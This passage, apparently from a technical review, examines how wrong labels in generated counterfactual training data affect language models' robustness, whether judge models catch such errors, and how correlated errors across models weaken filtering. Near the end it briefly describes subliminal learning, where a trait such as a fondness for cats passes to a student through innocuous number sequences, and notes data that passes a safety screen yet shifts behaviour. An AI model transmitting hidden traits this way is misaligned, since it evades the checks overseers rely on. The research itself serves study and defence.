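Here k is the number of irrelevant features in use, τ and M are their smallest and largest weights, γ is the average movement against the weights, C is the highest score, and σ measures how much the shift varies between examples. In the example above, with σ = 0.5, the probability is at least 86%. With 200 irrelevant features instead of 100, it is almost 100%, although the model would still do well on an ordinary test.

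The theorem doesn't involve wrong labels, but the researchers prove separately that fitting every wrong label can force a simple linear model to put a large weight on an irrelevant feature. In their simulation with 20% of the labels flipped, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

The condition on the direction of the shift is strict, though. In the simulation, the researchers chose that direction using the trained model's weights, which is more like a deliberate attack than a move from film reviews to product reviews. When they turned the shift away from that direction, the two accuracies began to rise and fall together again.

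Their image experiments showed the effect under a less contrived shift. In Colored MNIST, a model decides whether a handwritten digit is below five. The researchers flipped some of the labels and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label in training and predicted it less well in the test data. They trained networks of different widths until each fitted all its training labels. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy when few labels were wrong, but had lower out-of-distribution accuracy when many were wrong.

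A further experiment used more than 400 models fine-tuned to recognise objects in satellite images. The region of the world matched the label in 90% of the training images, and the out-of-distribution test used images from a later period. In the noisy runs, each label had a 50% chance of being wrong.

| Training labels | Did the model fit all of them? | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
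| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| Noisy, with no link between region and label | Yes | Almost none |

The models in the third row did not fit all the labels because they stopped training early, had stronger limits on their weights, or were narrower. So the reversal needed wrong labels, a spurious feature, and enough training to memorise the errors.

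According to these results, a team that trains several students on noisy data and picks the one with the best ordinary test score may pick one of the least robust. The results don't show how much the noise lowered accuracy, and a noise rate of 50% is about three times that of *DISCO*. The models also classified images, and the errors were random.

Language models sometimes memorise errors with less damage. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to answer even the mislabelled sums correctly, and only later memorised the wrong answers. At the end of training they reproduced these errors but still solved new sums almost perfectly. However, the new sums were like the training sums, so this tested only in-distribution accuracy.

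A team can check whether its student model has memorised label errors by comparing the model's predictions with the recorded training labels. If an audit finds that 17% of the labels are wrong and the predictions match 99% of all the labels, the student has either memorised most of the errors or learned a rule that reproduces them. If the predictions match only about 83%, the student has probably not learned most of the errors, and the reversal is less of a worry.

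Wrong labels can also damage a model's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how well image classifiers' scores separate familiar images that they misclassify from images of an unfamiliar kind. Switching from clean to noisy labels could lower this measure from about 71% to 50%, which is chance, even while the number of ordinary errors fell. In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), different kinds of label noise at the same rate led to similar accuracy but different success at detecting unfamiliar images. These results are more evidence that an ordinary test can miss damage, although detecting unfamiliar images is not the same as staying accurate under a shift.

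### How noise helps a shortcut

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) shows that, for linear models, wrong labels also reduce the advantage that real features have over spurious ones. Suppose genre predicts the true verdict for 90% of 10,000 reviews. A model that relies on the reviewer's opinion has to memorise only the mislabelled reviews, while one that relies on genre has to memorise every review whose genre and recorded label disagree.

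| Label noise | Exceptions if the model uses opinion | Exceptions if it uses genre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2,600 | 600 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 4,200 | 200 |

With n reviews, noise rate r, and a genre that predicts the verdict with probability q, the opinions match on average n(1 − q)(1 − 2r) more labels than the genre does. The factor 1 − 2r also appears in the classical rule for random noise. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and opinions are usually harder to learn than a genre word. When noise makes the difference small enough, relying on genre can require smaller weights overall.

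In simulations by Qiao and Low, label noise raised the error rate much more on the minority of examples where the spurious feature misleads the model than on the majority. An ordinary test set consists mostly of majority examples, so the added errors on the minority would have little effect on overall accuracy.

The effect was hard to find on real data sets. When Qiao and Low added wrong labels, training methods that are designed for distribution shift and also resist label noise showed no clear advantage over ordinary training. The researchers conjecture that reliance on spurious features is a smaller problem in practice than in the theory. More data also reduced all the error rates in their simulation, unlike in Sanyal's. The two simulations used different shifts, so there is no general answer to whether more noisy data makes a model less robust.

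The same count gives an encouraging result for counterfactuals. If 5,000 correctly labelled reviews each get one counterfactual, and 17% of the edits fail, a model that uses opinion has to memorise the 850 failures. A model that uses genre has to memorise 500 exceptions among the originals and 4,500 among the edits, because each edit keeps the genre and reverses the recorded label. The difference is 4,150, compared with 1,000 for 10,000 clean originals. By this measure, about 80% of the edits would have to fail before 10,000 clean originals protected the student better. This is a good reason to use counterfactuals even when some are wrong, though it doesn't justify leaving the 850 errors in.

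### Noise on the words that matter

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a linear model to explain when a predictor relies on a spurious feature. A hidden cause z affects two features, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ affects the outcome y:

x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃.

For simplicity, all the coefficients here are 1, and z and the three independent noise terms each have a variance of 1. Then x₁ and x₂ both have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1. The covariance of y is 2 with x₁ and 1 with x₂. Now suppose the predictor sees x₁ only through a measurement with extra noise of variance s. Least squares chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ that satisfy

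(2 + s)w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

The solution is

w₁ = 3/(3 + 2s) and w₂ = s/(3 + 2s).

The predictor relies more on the spurious feature as the real feature gets noisier. With perfect measurement (s = 0), the weights on the real and spurious features are 1 and 0. At s = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and at s = 3 they are equal.

This reliance helps on familiar data. At s = 1, using both features gives a mean squared error of 1.60, while the best predictor that uses only the measured x₁ gives 1.67, so an ordinary test would favour the two-feature predictor. But that predictor is less robust, because its error rises to 1.76 if x₂ is no longer related to x₁ in new data, while the simpler predictor's error stays at 1.67.

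A failed counterfactual resembles this measurement noise. The recorded label has changed but the words that should determine it have not, so those words predict the label less reliably. Failed edits might therefore push a student model towards spurious features. This is an interpretation, since Kaushik and colleagues did not study failed edits and describe even extending their own linear model to text as speculative.

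The analogy works better for failed paraphrases than for failed counterfactuals. If a paraphrase accidentally reverses the opinion in a horror review, the genre still matches the recorded label as often as before, so relying on genre still helps the student predict that label. Failed counterfactuals mostly break the link between genre and recorded label. Most horror reviews start out negative, so most failed edits of them are negative texts recorded as positive. Training on these edits makes the student rely less on opinion words, but it doesn't make "horror" a better sign of a negative review.

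Kaushik and colleagues tested their idea by replacing words in the training data with random ones, either in the rationales (the words people had changed or marked as deciding the label) or in the rest of the text. They left the test data intact. The table shows BERT's accuracy on natural language inference with two labels, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Test data | No damage | 20% of rationale words | All rationale words | All other words |
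|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 91.6% | 90.0% | 71.9% | 85.4% |
| SNLI with rewritten premises | 72.7% | 69.1% | 51.4% | 70.4% |
| SNLI with rewritten hypotheses | 84.7% | 80.4% | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| MultiNLI | 75.6% | 73.9% | 53.3% | 70.8% |

With all the rationale words gone, BERT's accuracy was near chance on the three out-of-distribution tests but still 72% on SNLI, probably because the model relied on phrasing patterns that the original pairs share. Corrupting a fifth of the rationale words lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on SNLI and about four points on the rewritten pairs. On MultiNLI it fell by only 1.7 points, so even in these results the size of the gap between SNLI and the out-of-distribution tests depended on the test.

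A linear classifier trained on film reviews lost about 11 points of accuracy on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp when random words replaced all the rationales. When random words replaced everything except the rationales, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp. In that second condition, BERT lost 16.1 points on film reviews and 13.6 on Yelp.

These experiments never changed the labels, so they are not direct evidence about label noise. In another experiment, closer to perturbation data, the same group used four older style-transfer programs to reverse the sentiment of film reviews, then trained BERT on the originals and the results. Its accuracy on Amazon reviews was between 61.8% and 78.4%, depending on the program. Training on the same number of original reviews gave 80.0%, and training on originals with human edits gave 83.3%. On Twitter posts, however, two of the four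 programs raised accuracy by more than six points over originals alone. The researchers did not measure how many reversals failed, and the programs also wrote clumsy text, so wrong labels may explain only part of the harm.

### Wrong labels and damaged text

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) is the most direct recent comparison of label noise with input noise. It tests small or old models (GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B) with noise in 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. The table gives accuracy on ordinary Yelp reviews.

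| Training data | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% wrong labels | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% wrong labels | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% wrong labels | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |
| 40% with typing errors | 90.9% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 40% with grammatical errors | 91.4% | 94.3% | 93.8% |

Wrong labels clearly did more harm than typing or grammatical errors, but the amounts of noise were not equal. Flipping a label makes the whole training target wrong, while a review with typing errors still had about 90% of its words intact. Kaushik and colleagues found that damage to the text can be severe when it affects the words that matter.

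The results for Llama-2 are also irregular. With 30% wrong labels, its sentiment accuracy was one point above the clean baseline, which could be chance on 1,000 test reviews. On question answering, its score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers, but only to 73.9 with 40%. Repeating the sentiment run at 40% with three other random seeds gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. A team can therefore learn very little from a single run at this noise rate, and could easily conclude from one lucky seed that its label errors were harmless.

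Accuracy also depended on which labels were flipped. At 40% noise, GPT-2's accuracy was 75.5% when the flipped examples had a strong influence on the model and 82.3% when they were random. This fits the view that random errors do the least harm.

The study can't show whether wrong labels harmed robustness more than ordinary accuracy, because it tested only on clean data of the same kind as the training data. The *HEAPA* experiment that deliberately corrupted answers has the same limitation, since all its scores come from maths benchmarks.

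*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes a test of how wrong training answers affected a larger model, GPT-4o. The test measured the model's accuracy in the subject of the training data and how often it behaved harmfully. Both improved markedly once at least half the training answers were correct, so ordinary accuracy would have given some warning of the harmful behavior. The fine-tuned models came close to the original GPT-4o only when at least 90% of the answers were correct.

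A decisive experiment would train the same student models on perturbation data with several rates of real generator errors, use several seeds for each rate, and measure both ordinary accuracy and robustness. None of these studies did that. There is good evidence from theory and image models that label noise harms robustness more than ordinary accuracy, but little from fine-tuned language models. The evidence is still strong enough that a team shouldn't call noisy data harmless after testing only ordinary accuracy.

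### Training on damaged text

Training on noisy inputs can help models cope with damaged inputs. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned code models on about 30,000 programming tasks whose instructions they had altered with typing errors, synonyms, changes of tense and similar edits. They left the answers unchanged. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the original instructions.

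They measured relative loss, which is the drop in score from clean to perturbed prompts divided by the score on clean prompts. The score is Pass@1, the percentage of problems a model solves on its first attempt. Each cell shows the result of fine-tuning on clean instructions, then on perturbed ones.

| Model | Clean prompts | Perturbed prompts | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 37.9 → 37.5 | 31.3 → 33.0 | 17.4% → 12.0% |
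| CodeLlama-7B, 32-bit | 35.4 → 33.0 | 25.4 → 29.3 | 28.2% → 11.2% |
| StarCoderBase-1B | 21.3 → 20.2 | 17.9 → 17.7 | 16.0% → 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 51.5 → 50.0 | 45.2 → 42.4 | 12.2% → 15.2% |

For the 16-bit version of CodeLlama, the relative loss fell by nearly a third, while the score on clean prompts dropped by 0.4 points. The score on perturbed prompts rose by only 1.7 points, or about three of the 161 test problems. Relative loss can also fall when a model gets worse, as it did for StarCoderBase-1B, which solved fewer problems with both clean and perturbed prompts. DeepSeek-Coder got worse on every measure.

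Most of the robustness came from fine-tuning itself, whether the training data was clean or perturbed. Before fine-tuning, the 16-bit CodeLlama solved 28.6% of problems with clean prompts and only 3.1% with perturbed ones. Averaged over all six models tested, training on perturbed rather than clean data raised scores by half a point on perturbed prompts and lowered them by one point on clean prompts.

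*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) also found small and uneven gains, this time with general instructions and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions and kept the correct responses. Llama-3.1-70B did best on MMLU when every training instruction was damaged. It scored 78.6% on intact test instructions and 72.8% on damaged ones, compared with 78.1% and 71.4% after training on clean instructions. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the difference on damaged instructions was only 0.1 points. The results on school maths problems are hard to interpret, because every model scored lower with a quarter of the test instructions damaged than with all of them damaged.

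Even completely shuffled instructions did little harm in a smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that the model could often work out the task from the accompanying input. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiments with static errors, the student could learn from the correct steps around a mistake.

For label-preserving perturbations, a filter should check whether the label still holds, not whether the text is well written. A judge that rejects every misspelled or awkward sentence would remove examples that do little harm and may help the student model handle real users' mistakes. It could also accept a fluent paraphrase whose correct label has changed.

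## Whether a stronger model can see the errors

The simplest filter has the judge give each edited text its own label and discards the edit if that label differs from the recorded one. This removes an error only if the judge does not make the same one. In the earlier lecture-hall example, a model asked for a contradiction wrote "The students are bored", which is neutral. If the judge also labels it a contradiction, the labels match and the error stays in the data. We cannot tell from the judge's accuracy how many errors the filter removes.

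### Same accuracy, different results

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 edits for a task with two labels, and 100 of the recorded labels are wrong. The judge also labels 100 of the edits wrongly. Because there are only two labels, a judge that is wrong about a mislabelled edit gives it the same wrong label. The result of filtering therefore depends on how many of the judge's 100 errors fall on the 100 mislabelled edits.

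| Judge's errors | Errors shared with the generator | Edits kept | Noise after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the generator's | 10 | 820 | 1.2% |
| Moderately correlated | 45 | 890 | 5.1% |
| Mostly shared | 80 | 960 | 8.3% |
| Identical | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |

All four judges are 90% accurate, but the first removes nine tenths of the errors and the last removes none. The retention rate is misleading here because it rises as the filter gets worse. A team whose filter keeps 96% of the edits might conclude that the generator did well.

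The share of edits on which both models are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study false claims that two models both accept. In the example it comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The second row of the table uses 0.39, the average correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured between pairs of judges on natural language inference. With three labels the problem is somewhat milder, since the judge must also pick the same wrong label.

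### Fifteen judges compared with people

*Truth or Twist?* is the most direct study of this problem in perturbation data. Wang and colleagues examined which judge models produce label flip rates close to those from human labels. In the first version of the study, five generators from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited news stories, film reviews and inference pairs. Fifteen judge models labelled the edited texts, and 90 people labelled samples of 45 edits from each setting.

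The researchers grouped the judges by their relation to the generator: the generator itself, models from the same family, distilled versions (trained on the output of a more powerful model), and independent models. They split the independent models by whether they had been fine-tuned on the data set in question. They counted how often each group came closest to the human rate and how often it was furthest away. The ratio of closest to furthest was 2.17 for independent judges without fine-tuning and 0.54 for the fine-tuned ones. A later version with four generators gave ratios of 3.5 and 0.23. Even the best judges differed from the human rate by 22.8 points on average, and a majority vote of all the judges was not reliably better. Wang and colleagues conclude that people need to stay involved.

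The fine-tuned judges, BERT and RoBERTa, were the most accurate on the original news stories but did badly on the edited ones. People judged that 62–87% of the edited stories had changed topic, depending on the setting, while BERT and RoBERTa classified only 13–46% as changed. Phi-4, an independent model that the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune, classified 60–71% as changed for one way of prompting the generator, which was fairly close to the human figures, but only 31–44% for the other.

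Wang and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the data set biases a judge. A classifier fine-tuned on ordinary news has probably learned that "Arizona Diamondbacks" means sport, and it may keep that label after an edit has changed the rest of the story. On a story as ambiguous as the one about Randy Johnson, "sport" may even be the better answer. Counterfactuals break associations like the one between the team's name and sport, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary texts doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on them. The BERT model of Kaushik and colleagues showed the same weakness on rewritten inference pairs. But fine-tuning doesn't always make a judge unreliable. The *DISCO* teacher was also fine-tuned on its task, and most of the edits it accepted passed a human check.

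The study's measure is also a weak test of a filter because it compares overall flip rates, not decisions about individual edits. If people find that 60 of 100 edits changed the label and a judge also finds 60, the judge gets a perfect score, even if the two sets share only 20 edits and the judge and the people disagree about the other 80. With 45 edits per setting, sampling error can also move a rate of 60% by about 14 points in either direction.

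The human labels are doubtful too. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, and the instructions described the edited texts as "explanations" of a model's behaviour, which may have confused people. On SNLI the human flip rate was 100% in every setting, while the judges' rates ranged from 42% to 91%. A perfect rate over several hundred edits is hard to believe. Wang and colleagues think the annotators followed inserted keywords, but a scoring mistake could also explain the figure. On film reviews, the human rates were 42% to 73%, not far from the 50% that random guessing would give, while the judges' rates were 62% to 98%. Part of the 22.8-point gap may therefore come from errors in the human evaluation.

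The paper describes its table of differences as judge minus human, but the signs make sense only as human minus judge. A reader who followed the description would think the judges found more flips on SNLI than people did, when they found fewer.

### What the judges' labels did to a student

In an appendix to the same study, Wang and colleagues tested the labels as training data. They fine-tuned BERT on 500 original texts, then on the same texts plus edits that one of the judges had labelled. The table shows mean accuracy over the five generators for one of the two prompting methods. The columns for edits show accuracy on held-out counterfactuals, measured against the annotators' labels.

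| Source of the edits' labels | News, originals | News, edits | Inference, originals | Inference, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits in training | 76.6% | 30.7% | 56.2% | 28.9% |
| The generator itself | 83.6% | 27.1% | 63.6% | 36.2% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.1% | 26.7% | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 86.6% | 26.8% | 60.6% | 26.8% |
| Phi-4, independent | 84.7% | 27.5% | 63.3% | 37.0% |
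| Mistral Large, independent | 83.5% | 25.2% | 64.3% | 28.7% |

Training on edits improved the student's accuracy on original texts, whichever judge had labelled the edits. On edited news, the student was less accurate than when it trained without edits, and this was true for every judge in the study. A team that tested only on original texts would have missed this drop.

The appendix is inconsistent about whose labels were best for original news and film reviews. It names the fine-tuned judges in one passage and the independent judges in another. The means support the fine-tuned judges, even though their flip rates were furthest from the human rates. These judges had learned from ordinary examples, so their labels may have reinforced the patterns that help on an ordinary test.

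Choosing a judge independent of the generator did not reliably help on the edited inference pairs either. Phi-4's labels gave the best result, but the generator's own labels did almost as well, and labels from Mistral Large, which was just as independent as Phi-4, gave no improvement. These test sets are small and inherit the doubtful SNLI labels, so differences of a few points mean little. The appendix therefore weakly supports the advice to choose an independent judge.

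### How often models make the same mistake

Better measurements of shared errors come from studies in which many models answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

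Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Knowing which companies made two models can also be a poor guide to how similar their errors are. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

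A judge is too lenient when it shares errors with the model it grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it sometimes rejected their correct answers. A stronger judge that filters a weaker generator's edits will likewise tend to overrate them, and so underestimate the remaining noise.

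Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how such similarity affects both judging and training. Two models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so their measure counts only agreement beyond that level:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Nine models judged written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model was right 51% of the time.

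Similarity was also correlated with how much a student learned. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 15 tasks and had them label training data for larger students. The field calls these labellers "weak supervisors" because they are small, but on average they were 4.1 points more accurate than the untrained students, so they were the stronger models by the definition used here. Training raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points on average, to above that of their supervisors. The gains were larger when student and supervisor made different mistakes. This remained true after allowing for the gap in accuracy, but the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35. The evidence is correlational because nobody had a way to make a model less similar without changing its abilities.

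Goel and colleagues found across 130 models that errors become more alike as models become more capable. This matters more now than in early 2025 because judges and generators have both improved a great deal. Better models make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be errors that other models also make.

### Adding more judges

A team might hope to solve the problem with a panel of judges. Kohli tested this on inference pairs that 100 people had each labelled, with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

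k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

A unanimous verdict was therefore less reliable than it looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those pairs. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8%. On another inference set, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

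On the 51 pairs that all nine judges on the panel got wrong, about half of the mistakes were incorrect contradiction labels, although only 16.5% of all the pairs were contradictions. GPT-3's typical failure in *DISCO* was to write a neutral sentence when asked for a contradiction. A filter that labels too many pairs as contradictions would accept many of these failures.

Some of the "errors" in Kohli's study are reasonable minority readings, since the pairs came from a collection built to study disagreement. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine model judges provided only about as much information as 2.7 independent votes. By a rough estimate, ten human labels provided as much as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so an extra human reader seems to add more new information than an extra model.

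The legal test showed the same limit. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Accuracy or independence

Choosing a judge from a different model family brings only a small benefit. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models assess true and false claims, and used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, though the rise disappeared when two families with only one model each were excluded. The benefit is small because correlation accounts for only about half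 of the false claims that both models accept. The other half would be expected even if their errors were independent.

The formula for shared errors shows how the two properties trade off. Take the earlier generator, with 100 wrong labels in 1,000 edits.

| Judge's error rate | Correlation with the generator's errors | Wrong labels that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 42 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 33 |
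| 5% | 0.36 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 38 |

Halving the judge's error rate helps more than using a judge from a different model family, as long as the correlation between the judge's and generator's errors stays the same. Most of the gain disappears if the more accurate judge also shares more of its errors with the generator, which the results of Kim and colleagues suggest may happen. These correlations come from models assessing fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text written by another.

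Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the shared errors among claims that two models accepted. A more accurate reading of either model's internal activity worked better than a detector built specifically for shared errors, which partly supports the case for a stronger judge. But the judge needs to be accurate on the edits, and *Truth or Twist?* shows that accuracy on the edits can differ greatly from accuracy on the original task.

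A team can find some shared errors without human labels by asking each judge about a claim and its opposite. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a judge that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error. For a film review, the team could ask separately whether the verdict is positive and whether it is negative.

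The check gives only a lower limit on the number of errors the judges share. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 contradictions but misses the 4 pairs in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one. In the experiments with ordinary model answers, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data set, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "yes".

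### Faults that a correct answer hides

Even a judge that shared none of the generator's errors would miss faults that leave the answer correct. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to 935 maths problems. The prompt for the first set showed only the problem. The prompt for the second also showed the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, then fine-tuned the same model on each set.

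On MATH-500, a test of competition problems, the model scored 95.1% after training on the first set and 78.9% after training on the second, a gap of 16.2 points. On harder olympiad problems, the gap was 27.2 points. Every solution in both sets had already passed a correctness filter, so such a filter could not have prevented these gaps.

The instruction to work towards the answer caused most of the loss. When the prompt showed the answer but asked the model to derive it first, the loss shrank to 4.3 points, and with two more neutral instructions it was about one point. Training only on solutions that stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning caused a loss of 29.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the others. Filtering out solutions that state the answer early can therefore recover some of the loss, but it is simpler not to show the model the answer.

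Multiple-choice tests showed no loss, which suggests that perturbations with only a label are at little risk. The risk is greater when the generator also explains the label, because it is usually given the label it must reach, as the models in *C-ing Clearly* were.

Some faults in training data are invisible to a reader. Cloud and colleagues (2025) use the term subliminal learning for cases where a student model picks up a trait from data that have no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too, answering questions with phrases like "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1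 models, and also with Qwen2.5-7B.

They did not observe it when the two models had different base models, so the risk mainly concerns a student built on the same base as the generator. Choosing a student with a different base would then protect better than adding a judge. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so the training method may matter as well. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still shift a model's behaviour.

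### A judge's errors and people's errors

If some errors will get through anyway, it matters whether a judge's errors harm a student more than people's errors do. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on a related task, detecting whether an answer is faithful to its source documents. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five versions of the same training labels and tested it on human-verified labels.

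| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.3 | 72.7% |
| From a judge model | 64.3 | 70.1% |
| With all the dissenting labels of selected annotators | 63.8 | 69.8% |
| With dissenting labels drawn from all annotators | 63.2 | 68.4% |
| With random flips | 63.1 | 73.2% |

Every kind of noise lowered the F1 score by two to three points, and the differences are too small to rank the kinds. The paper gives the amount of noise as 15% for every version, but it also reports that the judge's labels were 74.9% accurate, which would mean about 25% noise. If the second figure is right, the judge's labels did no more harm than the annotators' even though more of them were wrong.

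According to the introduction, errors tied to an example's content are much more harmful than random ones, but the results show no clear difference. This is some evidence that a judge's systematic errors are not especially damaging, at least when the test data resemble the training data. The experiment did not measure robustness to distribution shift.

Judge-made labels distorted the results far more when they were in the test set. A judge prompted with three examples had an F1 score of 69.2 on the verified labels but 92.9 on labels from a judge model, apparently the same one without the examples. The two versions make many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a correct answer. A team that checks its filter against another model's labels can be misled in the same way, so it needs human labels for at least a sample of the edits, including some that the filter accepted.

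## Whether filtering removes the examples that make a model robust

A filter can remove most of the wrong labels and still leave a student model less robust if it also removes the correctly labelled edits that would have improved robustness most. Those edits are often difficult examples, which can be hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones.

### Easy, ambiguous and hard examples

Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced a way to sort training examples by difficulty in *Dataset Cartography* (2020). They train a model on the data and, after each pass through it (an epoch), record the probability that the model gives to each example's recorded label. Over E epochs with probabilities p₁ to p_E, the example's confidence is the mean and its variability is the standard deviation:

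confidence μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability σ = √((1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²)

Four invented examples show how the measures behave.

| Example | Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1–4 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Wrong label, memorised late | 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

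Models trained on only the most ambiguous third of a data set did better out of distribution than models trained on all of it. One likely reason, which Liu and colleagues give, is that many ambiguous examples are exceptions to spurious correlations, and models take longer to learn such exceptions. But a model also needs some easy examples. Training failed on small subsets that contained only ambiguous examples.

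Hard examples were often errors. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, confidence on those examples fell. Among the examples that a confidence-based detector flagged as likely errors, 67% in WinoGrande (a set of commonsense puzzles) and 76% in SNLI had wrong or ambiguous labels. The rest had clear, correct labels, so deleting every flagged example would have removed good data too.

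The ambiguous group can also contain label errors, as the last row of the table shows. If training runs long enough for the model to memorise a wrong label, the probability it gives that label climbs from near 0 to near 1, and the mislabelled example looks ambiguous. Teams using these measures should therefore compute them from early epochs.

### Two filters that prefer different examples

*DISCO* keeps an edit if it sharply raises the teacher's probability for the new label. *WANLI* keeps the half of its generated pairs on which a model wavers most. Since those pairs have no labels yet, Liu and colleagues compute the variability for every possible label y and take the largest:

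σ(x) = max over y of the standard deviation of pₑ(y | x) across epochs e.

They get the probabilities from saved copies of a model trained on MultiNLI, so they don't have to retrain it. This assumes that adding one more pair to the training data would hardly have changed the model. The ambiguous example in the table would score at least 0.25. A pair that the model gave the same even odds at every epoch would score 0, because the formula measures how much the probabilities vary across epochs, not how even they are at any one epoch.

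An edit can pass both the *DISCO* and *WANLI* filters because they used different models. The *DISCO* teacher was trained on four inference data sets, while *WANLI* used a smaller model trained on one. An edit passes both filters if the stronger model gives its new label a high probability and the weaker model's predictions vary between epochs. These are probably the best edits to keep, since the label is likely to be right and the student can still learn from them. If both filters used the same model, they would choose nearly opposite examples, because an edit whose new label had a high probability from the first epoch onwards would pass the *DISCO* filter and fail the *WANLI* one.

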